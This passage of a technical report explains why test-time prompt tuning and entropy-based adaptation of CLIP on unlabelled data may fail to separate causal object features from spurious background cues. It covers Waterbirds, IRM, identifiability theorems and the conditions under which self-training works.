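# Can a prompt tuned on unlabelled test data tell causal features from spurious context?

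## How a model is adapted on unlabelled images, and what a shortcut is

CLIP is an image-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2021. It scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, so anyone can use it as a classifier by supplying the class names, without further training. Given a picture of a spider on a beach and the names "spider" and "crab", it often picks "crab". *Spurious Feature Eraser* (Ma, Zhu et al., 2024) found that CLIP classified only 42% of such pictures correctly, which is worse than random guessing. Masking out the beach raised accuracy to about 90%, so CLIP can evidently recognise the spider when the background doesn't interfere.

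Ma and colleagues made the pictures with image generators, picking animals that are hard for CLIP to tell apart and swapping their usual surroundings. The 42% is therefore a score on a deliberately hard case and doesn't show how often CLIP misclassifies spiders in general.

CLIP is a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks. Retraining it for each task is expensive and requires labelled examples. To avoid this, researchers have tried adjusting the model while it is in use, on the same unlabelled images it has to classify. Several of these methods aim to make the model rely on the object, such as an animal, and ignore the background, such as a beach. The questions are whether they can do this reliably and what they must assume about the data.

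### How CLIP picks a class

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers). *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million images from the internet and the text that came with them. Training pulled each image's vector towards the vector of its own text and pushed it away from the vectors of the other texts in the batch. Nothing in that objective separates an object from its surroundings, so if texts about crabs tend to accompany pictures of beaches, sand is a useful clue to the text.

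To classify a picture, the image encoder first computes its vector $v$. A user writes one short sentence per class, such as "A photo of a spider.", and the text encoder computes a vector $t_k$ for each. CLIP then takes the cosine similarity between $v$ and every $t_k$, a number that is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to one:

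$$p(y=k \mid x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(t_k,v)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\cos(t_j,v)/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities react to differences in similarity. CLIP learned $\tau$ in training, but Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier, $1/\tau$, at 100.

Suppose the beach picture has a similarity of 0.24 with the spider sentence and 0.26 with the crab sentence (invented numbers). At the cap, these become scores of 24 and 26. The probability of crab is then $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88, and the probability of spider is 0.12. If the gap of 0.02 were reversed, CLIP would give spider 0.88 instead, so a small movement of either text vector can flip a confident answer. The 0.88 depends only on the gap between the two scores and doesn't show which part of the picture produced that gap.

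### Prompts, and how to tune one without labels

The text vectors depend on the prompt, which is the wording around the class name. Radford and colleagues found that "A photo of a {label}." beat the bare class name by 1.3% on ImageNet, a standard collection of images in 1,000 classes, and that averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5%. The wording matters partly because class names can be ambiguous. A crane may be a bird or a machine, and a boxer may be a dog. But some of the sensitivity is harder to justify. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that putting "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than 5% on one dataset of everyday objects.

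Zhou and colleagues proposed to stop guessing at words. Before the text encoder processes a sentence, CLIP replaces each token (a word or a piece of one) with a vector of 512 numbers. Their method, CoOp, keeps the vector for the class name and puts free vectors in place of the other words, so that the input becomes

$$[V]_1\,[V]_2\,\dots\,[V]_M\,[\text{CLASS}]$$

Gradient descent then adjusts the $V$ vectors in small steps, while both encoders stay fixed. The vectors don't have to match any real word, which gives the method more prompts to choose from but makes the learned prompt hard to interpret. CoOp learns from labelled images, and each step raises the probability of the correct class. With 16 labelled images per class, it beat hand-written prompts by around 15% on average across 11 datasets.

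At test time the correct class is unknown, so the prompt can't be tuned by raising that class's probability. In *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022) tune the prompt on a single unlabelled image instead. They start from the four tokens of "a photo of a", each represented by 512 numbers, and adjust all 2,048 numbers. They leave the encoders unchanged to avoid distorting what those learned in pretraining. Their objective replaces the label by rewarding confident predictions that agree across altered copies of the image.

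This kind of adaptation is older than prompt tuning. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) described what they called fully test-time adaptation, which uses only the trained model and unlabelled test inputs. Ordinary fine-tuning needs labels for the new data, and domain adaptation needs the original labelled training data as well as the new images. Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid both requirements, because a model's owner may withhold its training data for privacy or bandwidth reasons, and a system in use cannot wait for new data to be labelled. In the rest of this report, "test-time adaptation" means changing a trained model, its prompt or its predictions during use, with unlabelled test inputs only.

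Their substitute for labels was entropy, a measure of how spread out the predicted probabilities are:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

With natural logarithms, an even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, the split of 0.88 and 0.12 has 0.37, and complete certainty has zero. Tent adjusts the model to lower the entropy of its predictions. It changes only the scales and shifts in the network's normalisation layers, which are less than 1% of the parameters. It works on batches of images because the model could trivially minimise entropy on a single image by giving all the probability to the class that is already most likely.

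Wang and colleagues made an empirical case for entropy. On artificially degraded images, more confident predictions were wrong less often, and heavier degradation brought higher entropy. Tent cut the error on a degraded version of ImageNet to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for a method that only re-estimated the normalisation statistics. But when Wang and colleagues moved a model from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

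Entropy falls when the leading class gains probability. For the spider image, that class is crab, so lowering entropy pushes the model further towards the wrong label. The formula doesn't account for whether the prediction is based on the animal or the beach. Lowering entropy reduces errors only if the model's confidence already tends to come from the right part of the image.

### Causal, invariant and spurious features

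A causal feature is a property of the input that determines the label, such as an animal's shape when the task is to name the animal. A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the label in some data but does not determine it, as with the beach here. "Context" will mean a spurious feature of the surroundings. An environment is a setting, such as a hospital or a season, in which someone collects data under one set of conditions. An invariant feature has the same relation to the label across environments.

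Invariance matters because one can test for it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can score well by classifying landscapes. Suppose that 80% of the cows stand in pasture in the pictures from one country and 90% in those from another. The link between cow and grass is strong in both, but the difference in its strength reveals that it is spurious.

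Invariant Risk Minimization makes the same point with a small numerical model. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The target $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and a by-product $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. In two environments, with $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$, the best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone is 1. For $X_2$ alone, it is 0.95 in the first environment and 0.98 in the second. Given both variables, least squares puts more than 90% of the weight on $X_2$, because $X_2$ tracks $Y$ with less noise than $X_1$ does. These weights predict well until someone interferes with $X_2$, after which the error can grow without limit. The paper's method, IRM, therefore looks for a representation of the data on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

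An invariant feature can still be spurious, although many papers come close to equating "invariant" with "causal". IRM can discard a shortcut only if the shortcut's link to the label varies across the training environments, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states explicitly.

Watermarks show how this can go wrong. Some ImageNet pictures carry Chinese watermarks, which earlier work had linked to the class "carton". Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, stamped random characters on 998 images and ran them through 20 standard networks trained on ImageNet. The outputs for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" also responded to the characters, and in some networks, such as GoogLeNet, as many as 285 of the 1,000 class outputs were sensitive to them. If every available environment draws on the same websites, with the same marks on the same kinds of product, the link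 between watermark and carton is constant. A search for invariant features will then keep that link, even though a watermark does not make an object a carton.

An invariant predictor can also be a bad one. A predictor that ignores its input is invariant, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) constructs a simple setting in which IRM prefers an invariant predictor that does worse on new environments.

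Whether a feature is causal also depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines a correlation as spurious if it links the target to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. The lake behind a bird is spurious when the task is to name the bird, but when the task is to name the habitat, the lake is relevant and the bird becomes the shortcut. The image is the same in both cases, so the text is CLIP's only indication of which task the user intends.

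Papers define "spurious" and "shortcut" in different ways. Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and found that only 12 (4%) defined spuriousness in causal terms, which is its meaning in statistics. Far more considered whether a correlation generalises to new data (44%) or is relevant to the task (36%). A correlation can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Moonlight, for example, is a stable and useful predictor of tides but does not cause them, because the moon's phase drives both. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) defines shortcuts as features that predict the label in training but fail under the shift met in deployment. A watermark that appears with cartons wherever the model is deployed is not a shortcut by that definition, but it is by the one used here, even though no accuracy score would reveal it until the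 watermarks changed. A method that reports better accuracy on new data may therefore have found causal features, or only features that were stable enough for the test.

### Three ways the data can shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. One kind is image corruption, in which noise, bad weather or a failing sensor degrades the picture but nothing else changes. The usual benchmark, which Wang and colleagues used for Tent, applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Class frequencies can also change. For example, a camera may record far more waterbirds in spring than in winter, while each kind of bird still appears in its usual places. In a spurious correlation shift, the link between context and label weakens or reverses, as when the spiders appear on the beach.

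Success against one kind of shift is weak evidence of success against another. When images are only corrupted, crabs still appear on beaches, so a model that relies on the beach can raise its score by detecting the beach better. Changes in class frequencies cause a different problem for methods that force the features to have the same distribution in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that this can impose the wrong kind of invariance, because the distributions of the causal feature and the label may themselves change.

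### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

To study the spurious correlation shift on its own, researchers need images in which they control the context. The most common choice is Waterbirds. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced this dataset, which was made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show ocean or lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. Each image belongs to one of four groups, defined by its class and background.

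In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background. Of its 4,795 images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. In the validation and test sets, half of each class appears on land and half on water, so the background no longer predicts the class. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images.

Average accuracy hides what happens in the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups in their average by their share of the training set, and waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of it. A model that got every one of them wrong would lose little more than one point. They therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four groups does worst. In the notation of a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, this replaces an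 average of the loss over groups $g$ with a maximum:

$$L_{\text{avg}}=\mathbb{E}_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y\mid g}[\ell(f(x),y)],\qquad L_{\text{wg}}=\max_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y\mid g}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

A standard network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds reached 97.3% accuracy on average but only 60.0% on its worst group. Their own training method raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%, though it requires a background label for every training image, and test-time adaptation is meant to work without that kind of annotation.

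Four groups are still a coarse division. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species inside the smallest group, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods fell notably.

CLIP never trained on the Waterbirds training set, so any shortcut it takes there comes from its pretraining. Ma and colleagues argue that shortcuts designed into a small training set are often absent from models of this kind, and they have a point, but the benchmark still catches something. In their tests a CLIP model with a smaller image encoder scored 67.7% on average and 40.0% on its worst group. With a larger encoder the average rose to 83.7% and the worst group fell to 32.9%. Judged by the average alone, the larger model is plainly the better one. (These averages run over the whole test set, so they are not comparable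 with the weighted 97.3%.)

A low worst-group score does not prove that the background caused the errors. A class name that CLIP handles badly would also lower a group's score, and the name "waterbird" itself partly refers to the bird's surroundings.

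## Theory: why the data alone cannot say which feature is causal

Photographs vary in too many ways to show exactly what unlabelled data can reveal, so it helps to consider just two features. Suppose that objects of class A are usually round and red, and objects of class B are usually square and blue. The classes are equally common. In the training data, shape and colour each match the class 80% of the time, and they are independent within each class. Shape and colour therefore indicate the same class in 68% of images, which includes the 4% where both are wrong.

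One of the two features is causal and the other is a shortcut. In use, the model receives a large batch of unlabelled images in which shape and colour agree in only 32% of cases, so something has changed. If shape matches the class with probability $p$ and colour with probability $q$, the share $a$ of images in which they agree satisfies

$$2a-1=(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

In training, the right-hand side was $0.6\times 0.6=0.36$. It is now $-0.36$, so exactly one of the two links must have fallen below 50%. Suppose the causal link held at 80% and the shortcut reversed, from 80% to 20%. The feature that reversed could be either colour or shape. The table gives the percentage of images in each cell and splits the new totals into class A plus class B.

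| Image | Training | In use, if colour reversed | In use, if shape reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round, red | 34 | 16 (8 + 8) | 16 (8 + 8) |
| Round, blue | 16 | 34 (32 + 2) | 34 (2 + 32) |
| Square, red | 16 | 34 (2 + 32) | 34 (32 + 2) |
| Square, blue | 34 | 16 (8 + 8) | 16 (8 + 8) |

Both cases give the same total for each combination of shape and colour, so no number of further unlabelled images can separate them. The class probabilities differ, however: a round blue object belongs to class A with a probability of 94% if colour reversed and 6% if shape reversed. A classifier that follows shape scores 80% in the first case and 20% in the second. Every rule, including a coin toss, averages 50% over the two cases, because for each combination of shape and colour, the shares of images it classifies correctly in the two cases add up to that combination's total.

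An unchanged table would not be reassuring either, since shape and colour also agree in 68% of images when both links have reversed.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, given unlimited data. Here, the causal feature is not identifiable.

### Swapping the cause and the shortcut

Labels for a few round blue objects would show which feature is causal in this case. But labels are not always enough, because datasets often mix images from several environments without recording which environment each image came from.

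The training data in the example could be an equal mix of data from two environments. Shape might match the class 80% of the time in both, while colour matches it 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. In the pooled data, each feature then matches the class 80% of the time. The pooled data, labels included, would be exactly the same if colour were the steady feature and shape varied between 90% and 70%. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) use these percentages for data such as molecules, where the features are parts of a network, and conclude that any learning algorithm must fail on one of the two versions.

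The problem also arises without the tie at 80%, as an example in *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows. In the first process, feature 1 determines the label with 75% reliability, and feature 2 copies the label with 80% reliability in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second process, feature 2 determines the label with 85% reliability, and feature 1 copies it with 80% or 70% reliability, depending on the environment. When the environments are pooled, both processes give 75% for feature 1 and 85% for feature 2, and all the joint probabilities match.

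Their theorem generalises this. For pooled data from several environments, one can always find another process that generates the same joint distribution of inputs and labels but has different invariant features, at least some of which were spurious in the original. The proof builds the new process in three steps:

1. Draw the old shortcut first, with its usual frequencies, and call it the cause.
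2. Draw the label from its observed distribution given that shortcut.
3. Draw the old cause from its observed distribution given both.

In symbols, with $x_s$ for the shortcut and $x_v$ for the invariant feature, this is

$$P(x_s)\,P(y\mid x_s)\,P(x_v\mid y,x_s)=P(x_v,x_s,y)$$

The equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any ordering of the variables, so it is hard to get around the theorem by collecting more data of the same kind. The new process may use any function, so an assumption that rules out some functions, or side information such as the time and place of each picture, can restore identifiability.

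Lin and colleagues tested real algorithms on a standard set of coloured handwritten digits, in which shape is causal, and on a mirror version they built, in which colour is causal. In the test data, the non-causal feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Knows the environments? | Test accuracy, shape causal | Test accuracy, colour causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
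| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

LfF gives extra weight to examples that a simple model gets wrong. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) introduces EIIL, which trains an ordinary classifier, splits the data into artificial environments in which that classifier's features relate to the label as differently as possible, and then applies an invariance method such as IRM. This works well when the ordinary classifier has learned the shortcut. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy by 18% over standard training. In both digit datasets, however, colour is the stronger predictor, so the ordinary classifier learns colour and EIIL discards it. Discarding colour is right for one dataset and badly wrong for the other. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires prior knowledge,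 either of the spurious feature or of a model that extracts it.

So a method without environment labels can score well because its built-in assumption happens to suit the benchmark. In the table, only IRM does well in both columns, and it is the only method given each example's environment.

### Why removing the labels cannot help

Test-time adaptation uses less information than these algorithms because it has no labels. If two processes produce the same joint distribution of images and labels, they also produce the same distribution of images. Anyone who has the labels can run a label-free procedure by ignoring them, so a label-free procedure cannot succeed where every procedure with labels fails.

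The theorem of Lin and colleagues concerns a single pooled dataset, so it does not directly cover a model that has already learned from labelled data and now meets a new environment. The differences between the old and new environments might be informative. The shape and colour example does cover this case. Shape and colour have the same relation to the training labels, and the new images show that one feature's link to the label has reversed without showing which.

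Jhawar and Wang (2026) prove a general version in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* They treat adaptation as using unlabelled evidence to choose between actions, such as keeping the model or changing it in a particular way. Suppose two equally likely worlds produce the same distribution of evidence but have different best actions. Averaged over the two worlds, every selection rule then picks the wrong action at least half the time. If a wrong choice adds at least $\Delta$ to the error, the average added error is at least $\Delta/2$. In the example, following the wrong feature lowers accuracy by 60 points, so the average loss is at least 30 points.

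Two worlds will rarely look exactly alike. For that case, Jhawar and Wang bound the probability of a wrong choice from below by

$$\frac{1-\mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the evidence looks the same in both worlds and 1 when it separates them completely. A small difference in the evidence thus buys only a small improvement.

According to the same paper, though, a method doesn't have to work out everything about the world it is in, as long as one action is best in every world compatible with the evidence. Richer evidence sometimes makes this possible. Suppose a classifier separates two classes with a threshold on one number, and a method adapts it by moving the threshold to the average of the new batch. If a new sensor adds a constant to every reading, this is the right correction. If the high-scoring class has merely become more common, the average also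 rises, but moving the threshold up increases the error. The average alone can't distinguish these situations, but the full distribution of readings may. For shape and colour, the full unlabelled distribution is the same whichever feature is causal, so no statistic computed from it can identify the causal one.

Minimising entropy does not identify the causal feature. Suppose a classifier learned in training to use both shape and colour. It is 94% confident when they agree and undecided when they disagree. As disagreements become more common, its average entropy rises from 0.37 to 0.54. Relying on either feature alone, with 80% confidence, would lower the entropy to 0.50, but accuracy would be 80% with shape and 20% with colour.

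### Known environments help only if they differ

IRM succeeded on both digit datasets because it was given the environments. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021) considers a researcher who knows the label, the environment and also which object each picture shows, as with several photographs of one person. It proves that the causal features remain unidentifiable, even if the researcher can intervene on the environment. In the paper's model, an object $o$ has causal features $x_c=g(o)$, and the label is $y=h(x_c)$. The data reveal only the combination $h(g(o))$. Replacing $g$ with any other invertible function, and adjusting $h$ and the function that produces the image to compensate, changes nothing observable.

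This proof is less damaging than it may seem. If one analyst records the causal feature as $o$ and another as $o^3$, both have the same information and can make the same predictions. The proof shows that a feature's encoding is arbitrary, not that a shortcut can be mistaken for a cause, which is the damaging part of Lin and colleagues' theorem.

Mahajan and colleagues give another example that is more worrying in practice. Many methods train a representation to have the same distribution within each class in every environment. In the example, one measurement equals the causal quantity plus an offset that depends on the environment, and another equals the offset alone. The first measurement happens to satisfy the condition in both training environments and classifies every training example correctly. Its accuracy drops to 62.5% in a new environment. Subtracting the offset would have given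 100% accuracy, but the resulting representation fails the condition.

Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, study causes that are observed only indirectly, for example through the pixels of an image. They allow unlimited environments, with interventions of any strength on every cause. Even then, searching for the predictor with the smallest worst-case error does not recover the causes, because the final prediction step can undo any invertible scrambling of them. Requiring that step to be linear constrains only one dimension of the scrambling. However, the complete function from image to prediction is unique in this setting, so Bing and colleagues note that their result does not prevent robust prediction, which is what a CLIP user wants. But their setting includes labels and interventions on every cause, and a model that adapts to a single unlabelled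 photograph has neither.

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, shows which sets of features are invariant when the features are observed directly and the environments are known. The result requires that the environments disturb every effect of the label and that they disturb every direct cause, and either condition can fail while the other holds. When both hold, the invariant sets are those that contain all the direct causes of the label and none of its effects. Many sets can qualify, because any feature that is not an effect can be added, but the smallest is the set of direct causes.

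*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) reports a simulation with two features in which two candidate sets are invariant across two environments, but only one remains invariant when a third environment is added. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) proves identifiability only under conditions on how the environments differ. Patel found that, with finite samples, two natural tests for invariance wrongly rejected invariant sets 49.3% and 100% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%.

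Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, who are not the group behind CoOp, put a number on how much environments differ. For each spurious feature $j$, they take its average value among inputs with the same invariant features $x$, and measure how far this average ranges across environments $e$:

$$\Delta_j(x)=\max_e \mathbb{E}_e[X_{\text{sp},j}\mid x]-\min_e \mathbb{E}_e[X_{\text{sp},j}\mid x],\qquad \gamma=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \Delta_j(X_{\text{inv}})^2\big]}$$

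With a single environment, the maximum and minimum coincide, so $\gamma$ is zero. The same happens with a hundred environments that share one shortcut. In the main model of Zhou and colleagues, each spurious feature equals the label times a strength, plus noise. If the strengths are the same in every environment, the invariant features cannot be identified, however large the sample.

If the strengths do vary, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

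$$n^*\propto\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $k$ is the number of invariant ones and $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Well below this threshold, every method has a worst-case error that stays above a fixed level. Halving $\gamma$ quadruples the requirement, so a few contrasting hospitals can be worth more than many similar ones.

The formula relies on the strong assumptions that the data are Gaussian and that the invariant features have a linear relation to the label. The shortcuts must also vary across environments in every direction, because a large $\gamma$ can come from one feature while others stay constant. This takes at least $d-k+1$ environments, or 503 for a 512-dimensional vector with 10 invariant dimensions. With fewer environments, identification is still possible if the shortcuts have a simpler structure.

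In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features found from 20% to 100%. Their evidence from photographs is harder to interpret. IRM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74% in the "low diversity" condition to 86% in the "high diversity" one, but the high-diversity condition also weakened the shortcut. Ordinary training, which doesn't use environments, improved even more, from 68% to 84%.

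Computation may also be a barrier. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which data from as few as two environments are enough to determine the invariant direction. Searching through all the candidates finds it from a moderate number of examples, but takes exponential time. They then show that any fast, reasonably accurate algorithm would also solve another problem, finding a hidden predictive direction that involves only a few of many variables.

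The barrier depends on that other problem being hard. This assumption is motivated by the planted clique problem, in which one must find a hidden, fully connected group in a random network, but Zhou and colleagues don't claim that it follows from the hardness of planted clique. The result also concerns deliberately constructed worst cases, so we can infer little from it about typical photographs. In their simulations, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method to reach the same accuracy. That fits the theory, but the comparison covers only the algorithms they tried.

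### What pretraining and class names add

None of these theorems takes the class names into account. In the shape and colour example, the names "A" and "B" don't indicate which feature matters, but "circle" and "square" would indicate shape, and "red" and "blue" would indicate colour. As with the bird and its lake, the names determine the task even when the images are the same. CLIP learned what these names mean from captions, and that meaning is a form of supervision.

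Pretraining can also help with less obvious names. A model pretrained on captioned images of spiders in kitchens, forests and bathtubs has in effect had data on the class from many environments, so its representation of a spider may depend little on any of them. In Jhawar and Wang's terms, this knowledge rules out some of the worlds that fit the unlabelled evidence, or at least makes them less likely.

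Suppose pretraining justifies a probability of $\pi$ that shape is the causal feature. A model that classifies by shape then has an expected accuracy of $0.2+0.6\pi$, which is 74% at $\pi=0.9$. The new images do not change $\pi$, because they are equally likely whether or not shape is causal. If pretraining favours the wrong feature, the model's accuracy is 20%, and the error cannot be detected from the unlabelled data.

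Some evidence suggests that pretraining favours the right features. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP is more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, and that larger CLIP models do better. It also finds CLIP significantly weaker than those classifiers when a class name is ambiguous or the image contains writing.

Web captions can also push the other way, because they record which things people photograph together. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured this with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words share a caption with how often they would do so by chance:

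$$\text{PMI}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

If "spider" and "beach" appear in the same caption a tenth as often as expected by chance, their PMI is $\log 0.1$, or about $-2.3$. PMI divides by the frequency of each word, so a pair does not score low just because one of its words is rare.

Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images, each pairing an ImageNet class with another object, and tested a CLIP model trained on 400 million public image-caption pairs. Accuracy rose with PMI almost in a straight line (a correlation of 0.97), and was 14 points higher for the 5% of images with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. Image generators might draw unusual pairs badly, so they also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs, keeping the main object and changing only what appeared with it. The correlation was weaker, at 0.75, but the gap was still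 10 points.

Using a larger model barely reduced the gap. Among four CLIP models trained on the same data, the gap on generated images was 14.8 points for the smallest and 13.4 for the largest. Fine-tuning on labelled images with pasted objects cut the gap on new images of that kind from 10 points to 1, but left the gap on generated images almost unchanged.

Waterbirds shows the effect of the background more directly. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, compared with 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. Awkward class names alone would not explain why CLIP recognises each class better in its usual habitat, so the background evidently affects its predictions.

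It is less certain how much pretraining favours the context in ordinary photographs. CounterAnimals is a collection of natural photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that every CLIP model tested scored more than 5 points lower on the photographs with uncommon surroundings. For some models, though, isolating the animal hardly changed the gap, so the background cannot be the whole explanation. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that accuracy on this collection also reflects confusion between similar species. Pretraining does break the tie between object and context, but accuracy alone does not show how often it favours the context.

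## Theory: assumptions under which unlabelled data can be enough

The shape and colour example has no solution because the unlabelled data fit both cases equally well. An extra assumption can exclude one of them. With such assumptions, researchers have proved that unlabelled data are enough in several settings, including self-training, augmented views and changes in how often each class appears in each context. Each proof depends on a condition that ordinary photographs may not meet.

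### Self-training when the context becomes noise

In self-training, a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled data. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, who are not the group behind the molecule example, proved that this can remove a shortcut. They study a classifier with the score

$$s=w_1\cdot x_1+w_2\cdot x_2$$

where $x_1$ is the causal feature and $x_2$ is the context. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. The classifier learned its weights from labelled data in which the context predicted the class. In the new data, the context is independent of both the class and the causal feature, and it follows a Gaussian distribution centred on zero.

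The algorithm starts from the learned weights and lowers the average of $e^{-|s|}$ over the new data. This quantity is a stand-in for entropy. It equals 1 when the classifier is undecided and approaches 0 as the classifier becomes confident. After each step, the algorithm rescales the weights to length 1, so it can't raise the classifier's confidence just by making all the weights larger. The procedure is equivalent to a form of pseudo-labelling that relabels the data after every step.

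Nothing in this objective refers to the context, but minimising it can still push $w_2$ towards zero. Suppose the causal feature alone gives an image a score of 3, and the context adds or subtracts 1 at random. The average loss is then $(e^{-2}+e^{-4})/2$, or 0.077, compared with 0.050 if the classifier ignored the context, so shrinking $w_2$ lowers the loss. But for an image with a causal score of 0, the loss is 1 without the context and 0.37 with it, so increasing $w_2$ lowers the loss. Whether $w_2$ shrinks overall depends on how many images have a causal score well away from zero.

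The theorem's conditions ensure that enough of them do. In the new data, the causal feature must form clusters, each with a single peak that is neither too wide nor too narrow, and a classifier using only this feature must be able to separate them well. The initial classifier must already have a low loss on the new data, put a weight of at least 1/2 on the causal feature, and depend little on the context. With the constant that Chen and colleagues suggest, the context's contribution to the score may have a standard deviation of at most about 0.17.

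Under these conditions, the weight on the context falls below any chosen level $\epsilon$ after a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The number of unlabelled examples in the guarantee grows as $1/\epsilon^4$, so halving $\epsilon$ takes 16 times as many. The general theorem guarantees only that the context loses its influence, not that accuracy is high. Chen and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches the best possible classifier in a simpler case, where the causal feature is a single number with a Gaussian distribution in each class.

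This does not contradict the impossibility results, because here the causal feature forms separate clusters while the context forms a single cloud, so the two look different even without labels. In the shape and colour example, by contrast, both features take two values, and the reversed one still predicts the class. Backgrounds in photographs can also form clusters. In the Waterbirds test set, the background is independent of the class, as the theorem requires, but land and water form two clusters, so a model could become confident by separating the backgrounds instead of the birds.

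If the initial classifier relies too much on the shortcut, self-training increases that reliance. In the extreme case, $w_1$ is zero, so every score comes from the context and increasing $w_2$ makes every prediction more confident. Self-training can increase $w_2$ even when the initial average loss is low. Images with very confident predictions contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so a small group of uncertain images can determine its direction. The condition on the clusters excludes this case by requiring a gradual transition between confident and uncertain images.

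Chen and colleagues observed both outcomes with a small neural network and coloured digits. In the labelled data, each digit appeared in its own colour with a probability of 95%, and in the new data the colours were random. Self-training raised accuracy on the new data from 82% to 91%. When the probability was 97% instead, self-training lowered accuracy on the new data from 72% to 67%. Before self-training, this second classifier scored 98% on data like its training data, so testing it on such data would not have revealed the problem.

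In a two-class version, self-training corrected 349 of 10,000 test digits and turned 86 correct answers into errors. In 271 of the 349 corrections, the average score moved further from zero and varied less with colour, which fits the mechanism in the proof.

Another experiment used photographs of celebrities. In the labelled photographs, all the men were blond and none of the women were, while the unlabelled photographs had the natural mix of hair colours. Self-training raised accuracy at recognising gender from 81% to 88%. Hair colour is still related to gender in the natural mix, so self-training can help even when a weak link remains. But the model also kept training on the labelled photographs, which test-time adaptation does not allow.

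### Less uncertainty as a sign of the invariant feature

Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features*, make a more direct assumption about how the two kinds of feature differ. They assume that, within a class, the invariant feature $Z_{\text{inv}}$ is less uncertain than the spurious feature $Z_{\text{sp}}$:

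$$H(Z_{\text{inv}}\mid Y)<H(Z_{\text{sp}}\mid Y)$$

The entropy here measures the spread of a feature within a class, while Tent lowers the entropy of the predicted probabilities. Their learned feature is a mixture, $Z=aZ_{\text{inv}}+bZ_{\text{sp}}$. The two parts are independent within each class, and both they and the mixture have a variance of 1 there, which forces $a^2+b^2=1$. A standard inequality then gives

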